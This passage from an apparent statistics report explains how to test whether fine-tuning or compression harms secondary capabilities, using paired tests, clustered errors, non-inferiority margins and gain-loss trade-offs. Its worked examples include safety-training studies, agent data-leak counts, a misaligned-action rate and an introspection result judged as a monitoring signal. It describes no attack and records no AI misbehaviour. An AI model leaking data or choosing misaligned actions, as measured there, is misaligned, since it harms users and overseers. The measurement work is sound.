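Going from two runs to three cuts the interval to less than a third of its width, and going from three to five halves it.

In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, for example, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on maths problems with answers in two incompatible formats. The order of the training examples changed which format the model used, and Chen wanted to know whether it also changed how many problems the model could solve in either format. In this report's terms, that capability is a secondary measure.

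For one comparison with three seeds, the differences in capability were −0.024, +0.061 and +0.070. Their average is +0.036 and their standard deviation 0.052. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives a standard error of 0.030. The average is therefore 1.20 standard errors above zero, far short of the 4.303 it would need to be significant. The 95% interval is

$$0.036 \pm 4.303\times 0.030$$

or from −0.09 to +0.16. Two of the three runs improved by 6 or 7 points, yet the data are compatible with an average loss of 9 points.

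Chen estimates that a sufficiently narrow interval would require 17 seeds. At the same standard deviation, the interval would extend about 2.7 points on either side of the estimate. This is a target for precision, unlike the power target in the previous section. If the true difference were 2.7 points, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Detecting a 2-point loss with 80% power in a one-sided test would take more than 40 seeds. Both seed counts are rough because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from three runs.

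Simpler tests have the same problem. The sign test considers only whether each run went up or down. With three seeds, its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.25, even if all three runs change in the same direction, while seven seeds that agree give 0.016 (*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, 2026). Approximate formulas also become unreliable with few runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) found that a formula for the power of a comparison between methods could be off by as much as 17 percentage points with three runs per method, and does not rely on the formula below five runs.

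The *t* interval also assumes that results vary roughly normally between runs, so if a recipe occasionally fails badly, three good runs will probably give a narrow interval that doesn't reflect the risk of failure.

### Related questions and repeated incidents

All the methods so far assume independent trials. Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. For a paired comparison, let *dᵢ* be the change on question *i* and *d̄* the average change. The clustered standard error is then

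$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cluster}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If questions in a cluster tend to change in the same direction, their deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If each question is its own cluster, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

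| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, translated | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 clustered questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H lost much less precision to clustering, so a team has to calculate the correction and cannot guess it from the number of clusters.

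Suppose the flattery team's 50 maths questions were ten long problems with five parts each. If the four losses all fell in one problem and the gain in another, the clustered standard error would be 8.0 points instead of 4.4. The exact McNemar test would also be misleading, because the four losses might have a single cause, such as one misread diagram. One problem got worse and one got better, which is no evidence of a loss.

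Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. If the team asks 50 questions ten times each and treats the 500 answers as independent, it gets a standard error of 1.8 points for the original model, but the correct figure for a claim about all similar questions, worked out earlier, is 4.8 points. The simplest remedy is to average the ten answers to each question and treat the 50 averages as the data.

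The same problem arises when an agent does several harmful things in one run. Suppose an agent has ten chances to leak private data in each of 20 runs, and leaks it six times in all, five of them in the same run. The leak rate per chance is 3%, with an ordinary standard error of 1.2 percentage points and a clustered standard error of 2.5. Counting runs is often clearer. The agent leaked data in 2 of 20 runs, or 10%, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 30%. The team can separately report the number of leaks in each run that had any.

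Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are few clusters. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them were still too narrow on small tests. A small sample may also not reveal the clustering. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* used 44 seeds and found a correlation of 0.64 between results that shared a seed, which made the true standard error 1.8 times the ordinary one. With only three of those seeds, the estimated correlation would have been 0.17. A team should therefore define its clusters from the way it collected the data, and not drop them because the correlation looks small.

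### Hierarchical models

A team that has a few questions on each of many topics can analyse each topic separately, which gives very wide intervals, or combine them all, which hides differences between topics. A hierarchical model is a compromise that treats the true accuracies on different topics as related and estimates from the data how much they vary.

Bowyer and colleagues use one for clustered questions. The model has an overall accuracy *θ*, and the accuracy on topic *t* varies around it:

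$$\theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big)$$

The number *d* controls how similar the topics are, and a large *d* means that all accuracies lie close to *θ*. If *d* and *θ* were known, and the model got *Y* of *n* questions right on a topic, the best estimate for that topic would be

$$\frac{d\theta+Y}{d+n}$$

Suppose the overall accuracy is 80% and *d* is 10. If the model gets 2 of 5 geometry questions right, its raw score is 40%, but the estimate is (8 + 2)/15 = 67%. If it gets 20 of 50 right, its raw score is also 40%, but the estimate is 47%. The less data a topic has, the more its estimate relies on the other topics, which statisticians call borrowing strength. In practice the method also has to estimate *d* and *θ*, and the intervals widen to allow for that. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried in their clustered simulations, only this one had the right coverage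 at every size, although the simulated data again came from the model that the method assumes.

NIST's report on benchmark and generalized accuracy, published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, uses a related kind of hierarchical model, called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability *p* that a model gets a question right depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

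$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}$$

The questions' difficulties follow a normal distribution, and the analysis estimates its spread. After separating a model's ability from the questions' difficulty, the analysis can calculate the model's accuracy on the test's own questions or on all similar ones. Data from many models help estimate how hard each question is, which can make comparisons between any two models more precise.

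This simple form assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for every model. For a side effect, that would mean the fine-tune lowers the left-hand side by the same amount on every question. A shift that takes one question from 80% to 74% would take another from 50% to 42%, and a third from 99% to 98.6%. A fine-tune that ruins the model's performance on geometry but doesn't affect algebra breaks this assumption, and the interval for the average change may be too narrow. The team can add a separate effect for each topic, but needs more data to estimate those effects.

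HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing evaluations, fits Bayesian hierarchical models. These suit nested data, such as several runs of each task and several tasks in each domain. The priors keep the estimates stable when a task has only a handful of runs, but they also influence the result most in those cases. A team should therefore repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and treat a conclusion that changes with the prior as unsettled.

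All these models assume that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the team has no reason to expect one group to differ from the rest. This assumption is risky in a search for side effects. If the fine-tune damages only geometry, a hierarchical model will pull the geometry estimate towards the estimates for the undamaged topics and make the damage look smaller. When the team has a reason to worry about one topic, it should analyse that topic separately as well.

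Borrowing strength can also help with training runs. Suppose the team has trained five recipes three times each. If every recipe varies equally between runs, the team can combine the five estimates of the spread, which lowers the multiplier for each recipe's interval from 4.303 to 2.228. Each recipe's average still comes from its own three runs, but the interval is about half as wide. The recipes may not vary equally, though, since one that sometimes breaks down varies more than a stable one, and with three runs each the team would be unlikely to notice.

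## Showing that a secondary measure has not got worse

Papers on fine-tuning often claim that the model kept its other capabilities. For example, *Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) trained two small models to rate biological solutions to engineering problems more highly. It tested the change in this primary measure for significance and corrected for testing two models. For the secondary measures, five standard benchmarks, it lists the scores before and after training and concludes that there was no "capability degradation".

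The paper describes every score as well within 2.5% of the original, but doesn't mention choosing that limit in advance. One model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 2.4 points. The usual ARC-Easy test has 2,376 questions. If fine-tuning switched 10% of the model's answers between right and wrong, the drop was 3.7 standard errors, and even with 20% it was 2.6. A test for harm would probably have found a significant loss.

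If they had run such a test and found no significant loss, that would not have supported their claim either. A test for harm starts from the assumption that nothing changed, and with little data it is unlikely to reject that assumption even if there was harm. A team could almost guarantee a result of "no significant loss" by testing the model on fewer questions.

### Reversing the burden of proof

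A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as the margin. Let Δ be the true change in accuracy, negative for a loss, and *m* the margin. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: \Delta \le -m \qquad\qquad H_1: \Delta > -m$$

The test starts by assuming *H*₀, and *H*₁ is the claim the team wants to support. The team adds the margin to the measured change and divides by the standard error. If the result is above 1.645, the team can reject *H*₀ at the 5% level and report that the measure is not worse by more than the margin. With too little data, the standard error is large and the team cannot reject *H*₀, so it can no longer pass the test by asking fewer questions.

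The team can apply the same rule by computing a 90% confidence interval for the change and checking that its lower end is above −*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, and the test uses only one side.

An equivalence test also rules out a gain as large as the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests (TOST), one against Δ ≤ −*m* and one against Δ ≥ *m*. Both tests succeed when the whole 90% interval lies between −*m* and *m*. The team does not need to correct for running two tests, because the true change cannot be beyond both limits at once. At most one of the two hypotheses is therefore true, and the team has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

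For maths, the flattery team needs only the non-inferiority test, because nobody minds a gain. For willingness to admit ignorance, the team should test for equivalence, because a model misleads people if it admits ignorance too rarely and is useless if it admits it too often.

Both tests work with any sound interval, including the adjusted and clustered ones. For a claim about a recipe, the interval has to come from the variation between training runs. In Chen's three-seed comparison, the average gain was 3.6 points, with a standard error of 3.0. The multiplier for a 90% interval from three runs is 2.92, so the lower end is a loss of about 5 points. Despite the average gain, Chen's data could therefore support "not worse" only with a margin above 5 points.

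### The flattery case

The fine-tuned model scored 6 points lower in maths, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The 90% interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 1. (With the Bonett-Price adjustment, it runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of 2.5.)

The team had set its margin for maths at 2 points, but the comparison would be undecided even if the team could tolerate a loss of 5. It could not report "worse", because the interval includes zero, or "not worse", because the interval includes losses far greater than 5 points.

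The test was unlikely to give a favourable result. With five flips in 50 questions, the 90% interval is about 14 points wide, too wide to fit within the 10-point range from −5 to +5. The equivalence test would therefore have failed whichever way the five questions had flipped. The non-inferiority test would have passed only if at least four of the five flips had been gains.

### How many questions the tests need

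Planning a non-inferiority test is like planning a test for harm with the two hypotheses swapped. The test now has to rule out a loss of *m* when the true change is zero. The difference to detect is still *m*, so the earlier formula gives the number of questions needed for 80% power, with *m* in place of *d*: the flip rate times ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)². At a flip rate of 10%, a 5-point margin needs 248 questions and a 2-point margin needs 1,546, as before.

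Showing equivalence takes a larger sample because both tests have to succeed. If there is no true change, the team can allow each test only a 10% chance of failure, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 and the required sample sizes rise to 343 and about 2,140.

All these figures assume that the fine-tune had no effect on maths performance, which is optimistic. If it caused a small, tolerable loss, the true result is closer to the margin, and the team needs more questions to show that the loss is within it. The next table gives the number of questions needed for a non-inferiority test at a 10% flip rate.

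| True change | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 point | 170 | 690 |
| None | 250 | 1,550 |
| Loss of 0.5 points | 310 | 2,750 |
| Loss of 1 point | 390 | 6,200 |
| Loss of 2 points | 690 | no number is enough |

When the true loss equals the margin, the test passes only 5% of the time, however many questions the team asks.

Small margins for grave errors require an especially large number of trials. The flattery team's margin for missing medicine warnings was 0.1 percentage points. Even if the fine-tune changed only 0.2% of those answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the team would need about 12,400 questions to rule out an increase that large.

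### Flip rates on real benchmarks

To use the formula, a team needs a flip rate for its own benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates flip rates from published question-by-question results for compressed models and their originals. The table gives the median flip rate for each of ten benchmarks and the number of questions needed for a 2-point margin. The last column is recalculated for an equivalence test with 80% power.

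| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Singh's figure | Equivalence at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
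| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 14.1% | about 2,180 | 3,020 |
| All comparisons together | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The last two columns differ because Singh describes the test as an equivalence test but uses 0.842 in the formula. That value gives 80% power for non-inferiority but only 60% for equivalence, even when there is no true change. A team testing for equivalence would need about 39% more questions to reach 80% power.

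Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because compression flips fewer of its answers. Even so, the 198-question version of GPQA is far too short to show non-inferiority with a 2-point margin. At the median flip rate, the smallest margin it could support is about 4 points.

Without pairing, the typical comparison would need 7,722 questions instead of 1,855.

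These flip rates come from compression, and a fine-tune may flip more answers. They also vary within each benchmark. On GSM8K, a quarter of the comparisons had flip rates of 19.8% or more, which would require at least 3,068 questions. The MMLU-Pro row is based on only five comparisons. Singh recommends planning with the upper quartile to be cautious, and measuring the flip rate directly for any benchmark not in the table.

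### Flips and net change

Singh's collection contains 1,707 comparisons, each between one compressed model and its original on one task. The models have between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. The median flip rate was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so flips were about five times the net change. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

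The five-to-one ratio of flips to net change depends partly on the length of the tests. If a change does no harm on average, the net change gets closer to zero as the test gets longer, while the flip rate stays about the same. At a flip rate of 12%, flips would typically be about 5 times the net change on 100 questions and 16 times on 1,000. The ratio is therefore of little use for comparing compression methods unless the tests are equally long.

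The verdicts are more informative. The collection consists of compressed versions of 2023-era models that volunteers submitted to a public leaderboard, and newer releases from one vendor.

| | Volunteers' models | Vendor's models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
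| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer models changed much less, but the share of undecided comparisons was no lower. About 71% of comparisons in the whole collection were undecided. Many of the tests were short, and Singh warns that the collection reflects what evidence people publish, not how compression behaves in general.

Singh credits Dutta and colleagues with using flips to measure compression damage, as do Kübler and colleagues. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip when nobody has changed the model. They reran Llama-3.1 8B in four ways that should in theory make no difference: with the same command, with different serving software, on one processor instead of eight, and on another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, and none of the reruns showed a significant loss.

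There is also no expected number of flips for a harmless change, so a team has nothing to test the count against. On the larger Llama-3.3 70B, Kübler and colleagues found a significant drop of 0.29 points with a flip rate of 4.2%. That rate is below the 5% that Dutta and colleagues had treated as a sign of change.

Flips still matter to anyone who relied on a particular answer, because improvements on other people's questions don't help a user whose question the model now gets wrong.

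### What published claims report

Singh also audited claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, starting with 17 from method papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. One dropped out because its source did not contain the quoted sentence, which left 16.

None of the 16 papers stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number they had measured. None released the question-by-question answers for the tasks behind its claim, although three released them for other tasks. Without those answers, an outsider cannot run a paired test.

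Five claims came with too little usable information for any calculation. For the other 11, Singh estimated a flip rate from similar comparisons in the collection and calculated how many questions were needed for a 2-point margin. Ten of these claims were based on enough questions. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, was based on 1,838 questions, fewer than the estimated 2,010 needed. That shortfall depends on the estimated flip rate of 13.0%. At 11.8%, 1,838 questions would have been enough.

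The audit is therefore much stronger evidence of poor reporting than of tests that were too small. The threshold was also lenient, because it used the formula that gives only 60% power for equivalence. An earlier version counted the tests behind four claims as too small, but Singh withdrew that count because it had treated the sources' own measured changes as their margins. Language models extracted the details of each claim in two sessions, and one person settled the disagreements, so nobody has independently checked the classification. The 16 claims are also not a representative sample of the field.

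### When the winner depends on the calibration sample

GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, both store a model's weights at low precision and use a small sample of text, the calibration sample, to limit the error this introduces. Singh compared the two on four models and two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. He ran each of these eight comparisons with five calibration samples, using the same samples for both methods.

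In 5 of the 8 cases, which method was more accurate depended on the calibration sample. The plan, written in advance, had required at least three such cases. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between the methods was 0.58 points, while 17.7% of the answers differed in correctness. At that flip rate, even Singh's lenient formula requires 2,730 questions for a 2-point margin, but the experiment used 1,000.

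The count of five reversals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if two methods are equally good and each sample favours one at random, all five samples will agree only once in 16 times. Three of the reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh acknowledges that the test was too short to measure most of the gaps. The two on MMLU are better evidence, because accuracy there varied between calibration samples by many times the error from the choice of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ's accuracy had a range of 4.0 points, more than twice the average gap of 1.7 points between the methods.

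A calibration sample plays the same role in compression as a random seed in training, so a claim about the method needs several samples. Averaging over five samples helped. In six of the eight comparisons, the winner on average stayed the same in more than 95% of resamplings. Singh does not claim that five is enough in general.

### Quoting the tightest margin

A team that has not set a margin in advance can instead report the smallest margin that its data would support. For equivalence, this is the size of the measured change plus 1.645 standard errors. For non-inferiority, it is the loss at the lower end of the 90% interval. The flattery team could report that its data rule out a loss in maths of more than about 13 points.

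*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method to show that two language models lacked the ability to detect changes inside themselves. The study altered some of the numbers inside each model while the model processed a question, then asked it whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that a model's report would rank an altered run above an unaltered one, so guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was about 50.07%. The data ruled out an advantage over guessing of 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, but not one of 0.10.

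Readers can compare such a bound with whatever margin matters to them. A monitoring signal with an advantage of a tenth of a point is too weak to use, so Ferrara's result is useful even without an agreed margin. A bound of 13 points in maths is useful mainly as a warning, and the team should not adopt 13 points as its margin after seeing the result.

The bound also covers only chance error. Ferrara dropped pairs in which a model gave an unreadable answer. Counting those answers as no evidence of detection, which would have been equally defensible, moved a related score by 32 times the original estimate and reversed its sign. When a scoring choice matters that much, the team should calculate the bound both ways.

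### Significant and negligible

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same types of logic puzzle in English and Korean, and set an equivalence margin of 10 points in advance. For the 12 models that solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, the gap between languages ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. All 12 passed the equivalence test after Holm's correction.

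On three puzzle types, the items in the two languages matched one to one, so Choi and colleagues could also run McNemar tests. These found differences of at most 4.8 points for four of the models. This is compatible with the equivalence result, because a difference can be greater than zero, which is what the McNemar test detects, and still be smaller than the equivalence test's margin of 10 points. The McNemar tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce fewer than one false positive in 12 tests on average.

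Whether 4.8 points is negligible depends on the margin. Choi and colleagues chose 10 points because they had defined their difficulty levels to within 10 points, not because they had assessed how a gap of that size would affect Korean users. The flattery team used a margin of 2 points and would have treated the same gap as serious. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the largest gap, the tightest margin the published scores support is about 7 points.

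Based on the published counts, only 11 of the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's collection showed both a significant difference and equivalence within a stricter margin of 2 points.

A team with such a result should report both that the measure got worse and that the loss was smaller than the margin. The model passes, but small losses can add up. If each new version is 1 point worse than the one before, each passes a test with a 2-point margin, but after five new versions the model is 5 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with one fixed reference model guards against this.

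### Claiming that nothing got worse

Claims about side effects usually cover several measures at once. Northen and Wang make theirs for five benchmarks on two models, which is ten comparisons. To support such a claim, every comparison has to pass its own non-inferiority test. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that a harmless change passes all ten is

$$0.8^{10} = 0.107$$

or about 11%. If the tests are positively correlated, the chance is usually higher, but it cannot exceed 80%.

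For an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, each test needs 97.8% power. At a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, that means about 3,350 questions per measure instead of 1,550, or 33,500 in total. Even a true loss of half a point on each measure, well within the margin, makes passing all ten much less likely. With 1,550 questions per measure, a model with those losses would pass all ten tests in only about one in 200 studies.

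When a team tests several secondary measures, a failed test is weak evidence that that measure got worse. If seven measures pass and three are undecided, the team can claim that the seven did not get worse by more than their margins and report the other three as undecided.

Pooling all the questions into one test needs far less data, but it supports only a claim about the average. If a model loses 15 points on one of ten equally long tests and stays the same on the others, its average falls by 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point margin.

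## Weighing a gain against a loss

A loss beyond the margin doesn't always mean a team should abandon a change. If the fine-tune makes the model much less flattering, the team may accept a somewhat lower maths score. To decide, the team needs the size of the gain, the size of the loss and the uncertainty in both. Huang and colleagues' study of the safety tax gives only the scores, but a reader can work out the uncertainty from them.

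### A published trade-off with intervals

SafeChain training reduced s1.1-32B's harmful answers by 29.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 34. The reasoning scores that Huang and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Loss | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 10.0 points | loss of 34 to gain of 14 |
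| GPQA | 116 of 198 | 102 of 198 | 7.1 | loss of 17 to gain of 3 |
| MATH500 | 458 of 500 | 437 of 500 | 4.2 | loss of 8 to loss of 0.4 |
| Average of the three | – | – | 7.1 | loss of 16 to gain of 2 |

The intervals are unpaired because the paper gives only totals. If 10% of the MATH500 answers had switched between right and wrong, a paired analysis would put the MATH500 loss at 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.2.

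The average loss, which Huang and colleagues emphasise, is larger than the loss on MATH500 alone but is weaker evidence, at only 1.6 standard errors. The average weights each benchmark equally, so the 30 AIME problems account for 84% of its variance, and including them turns a fairly clear loss into an unclear one. If every question counted equally instead, the loss would be 38 correct answers out of 728 questions, or 5.2 points, which is 2.7 standard errors. But 69% of those questions come from MATH500, so that figure mostly describes competition maths. A team could defend either weighting, as long as it chose before seeing the scores.

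With the other dataset, DirectRefusal, the same model lost 8 correct answers on AIME, 46 on GPQA and 214 on MATH500, so its overall accuracy fell however the three benchmarks are weighted. The MATH500 loss is about 17 standard errors.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other models on GPQA, and say that they show a similar trend. With SafeChain, the results were:

| Model | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Correct on GPQA, of 198 | 95% interval for the change on GPQA |
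|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 604 → 308 | 116 → 102 | loss of 17 to gain of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 507 → 421 | 110 → 108 | loss of 11 to gain of 9 |
| LIMO-32B | 295 → 305 | 98 → 82 | loss of 18 to gain of 2 |

None of these losses is significant on its own. LIMO-32B didn't become safer, so there is no gain to weigh against its possible loss. DirectRefusal again had much clearer effects. It reduced these two models' correct answers on GPQA by 30 and 29, about three standard errors each.

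### What another training run could change

Huang and colleagues report no spread between training runs, so all these intervals apply only to the checkpoints they tested.

Variation between fine-tuning runs could change the conclusion about SafeChain. If MATH500 accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of the loss would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 points, and the 4.2-point loss would no longer be significant. The safety gain would still be about ten times its standard error. For DirectRefusal, the standard deviation between runs would have to exceed 21 points before its loss on MATH500 became doubtful.

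Repeating a run sometimes takes a lot of computation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using about 20,000 processor-hours per run. A model whose training data included extra synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. Average accuracy over seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal safety tax.

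The error bars for misalignment cover variation across eight ways of presenting each question, but not differences between training runs. The gain is probably too large for such differences to explain, especially since misalignment also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that the synthetic documents were not written to match. The loss is much less certain, because a spread of 2 or 3 points between runs could make a 4-point loss disappear or nearly double.

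### Does SafeChain lower reasoning accuracy?

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who created the dataset, report in *SafeChain* that fine-tuning made DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion weights safer while preserving their maths and coding performance on every benchmark. Huang and colleagues say their own result contradicts this.

Both results could be right. The SafeChain examples contain reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model, so they resemble what a DeepSeek model would write. Huang and colleagues suggest that such familiar text may do less damage, but their data can't establish this. On GPQA, s1.1-32B lost 6.1 points more than the DeepSeek model, a difference with a standard error of 7.1 points.

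*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper that Huang co-wrote, provides better evidence. Training s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal lowered its average over four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the training examples in its own words, the average fell only to 48.7%. On MATH500, the model trained on the original examples solved 51 of the 500 problems, and the one trained on the rewritten examples solved 328. That gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions, and it probably didn't come from one unlucky run either.

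The paper describes the safety of the rewritten version as comparable, which is fair for most of its safety tests. But on WildJailbreak, a set of 250 disguised harmful requests, safe answers fell from 247 to 228, a drop of about four standard errors. Rewriting the examples recovered most of the lost reasoning ability but made the model slightly less safe.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* that their method eliminates the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. At each training step, it calculates one update to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. The mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step on the kind of reasoning in the training data, so small losses can still build up.

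In tests of a 7-billion-weight model, average capability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Most individual scores changed little, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. These percentages are consistent with solving 10 fewer problems out of 166. That drop is only 1.1 standard errors, so the data don't show whether the change reduces capability.

### Estimating the gain and the loss together

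Separate intervals for the gain and the loss don't give the probability that a change is good overall. For that, the team has to estimate both from the same simulated repetitions of its study:

1. Draw training runs at random from those it has, with replacement. Use each drawn run for both measures.
2. Draw questions for each measure in the same way, keeping the answers of the original and fine-tuned models together.
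3. Calculate the gain and the loss, and plot them as one point.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

The region that contains 95% of the points is the joint region. The share of points in any part of the plot estimates the probability of that outcome. (Strictly, this treats the simulated results as plausible true values, much as a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior would.)

Suppose the flattery team used 200 prompts in which a user states a false belief. The original model agreed with the user in 90 of them and the fine-tuned model in 60. Fine-tuning removed the agreement in 40 cases and introduced it in 10. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4, and the loss in maths is 6 points, with a standard error of 4.4. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% joint confidence region is an ellipse. It extends 2.45 standard errors in each direction, rather than the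 1.96 used for a single value, because it has to contain both true values at once.

The team's margin for maths is 2 points. If it considers a gain of at least 10 points worth having, the probabilities are roughly:

| | Maths loss of at most 2 points | Maths loss above 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery falls by at least 10 points | 17% | 76% |
| Flattery falls by less than 10 points | 1% | 6% |

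The gain is very probably real, but the change probably also causes a loss larger than the team's margin. These figures are approximate because they rely on only five flipped maths questions, and they apply only to the one checkpoint.

Resampling also works poorly with few training runs. Three runs can be resampled into only ten different combinations, and the resampled results understate the variance between runs by a third on average. With so few runs, it is better to simulate the variation from a *t* distribution.

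### Why the two errors may be related

The calculation above assumed that chance errors in the gain and the loss were unrelated. That is reasonable for one checkpoint tested on separate sets of questions, but less so for a training recipe, because each run affects both measures. A run that happens to change the model more than usual may both reduce flattery more and harm maths more.

The uncertainty in the overall value of a change depends on how the gain and the loss are correlated across runs. Suppose each has a standard error of 3 points, and the team values them equally. If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gain minus the loss is 4.2 points. If runs with larger losses also tend to have larger gains, with a correlation of 0.7, it is only 2.3 points. With a correlation of −0.7, which could happen if some runs go badly overall, it is 5.5 points.

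Three training runs are too few to tell which case applies. Even if the two errors were unrelated, their correlation across three runs would be above 0.8 or below −0.8 in 41% of studies.

Sharing a baseline also correlates the errors in two comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared SafeChain and DirectRefusal with the same 12 correct AIME answers from the original model. If the original model was lucky on those problems, both datasets look more harmful than they are. The errors in the two AIME losses have a correlation of about 0.6, so neither loss independently confirms the other. Scoring two properties of the same answers, such as length and accuracy, can also produce correlated errors.

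### Loss per unit of gain

A trade-off can be summarised as the ratio of the loss to the gain. On s1.1-32B, SafeChain lowered the MATH500 score by 0.14 points for each point by which harmful answers fell, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 0.72. The ratio is useful here because both reductions in harmful answers are large and well measured.

The ratio of loss to gain is unreliable when the gain is close to zero. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points and harmful answers rose by 1 point, so the ratio is 8.1 / −1 = −8.1. If there had been 20 fewer harmful answers in 1,000, a difference of only one standard error, the ratio would have been +8.1.

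Edgar Fieller's method gives an interval for the ratio of loss to gain. The interval includes every ratio *R* for which the loss minus *R* times the gain is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. For SafeChain on s1.1-32B, the ratio on MATH500 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.28. For the DeepSeek model, the interval on GPQA runs from −1.2 to 1.5, which gives almost no information. LIMO-32B has no finite interval because its gain could be zero.

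A subtraction avoids this problem. The team decides how many points of reduced flattery one point of maths is worth, call it *w*, and calculates

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{gain} - w \times \text{loss}$$

| Value of one maths point (*w*) | Net benefit | Standard error | Probability that the change is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 3 | 9.4 | 62% |
| 3 | −3 | 13.6 | 41% |

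If the team values both measures equally, it has enough evidence to go ahead. If it values a maths point two or three times as much as a flattery point, 50 maths questions are too few to decide, and it should test more maths questions before more flattery prompts.

### What a composite score hides

Papers often combine safety and capability into one number. That number still implies a value for *w*, but readers can't easily see it. Sun and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of average safety *S* and average capability *C*:

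$$H = \frac{2SC}{S+C}$$

For small changes, one point of capability counts as much as (*S*/*C*)² points of safety, where *S* is the safety score and *C* is the capability score. The original 7-billion-weight model scored 44.0 for safety and 65.5 for capability, so a capability point was worth 0.45 safety points. After training, the scores were 92.8 and 64.8, and a capability point was worth 2.05 safety points. The change in scores had more than quadrupled the value of capability relative to safety, although nobody had decided to value it more.

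The composite score, a harmonic mean, can also hide a severe loss. With safety at 92.8, average capability could have fallen from 65.5 to 37 before the composite dropped below the original model's.

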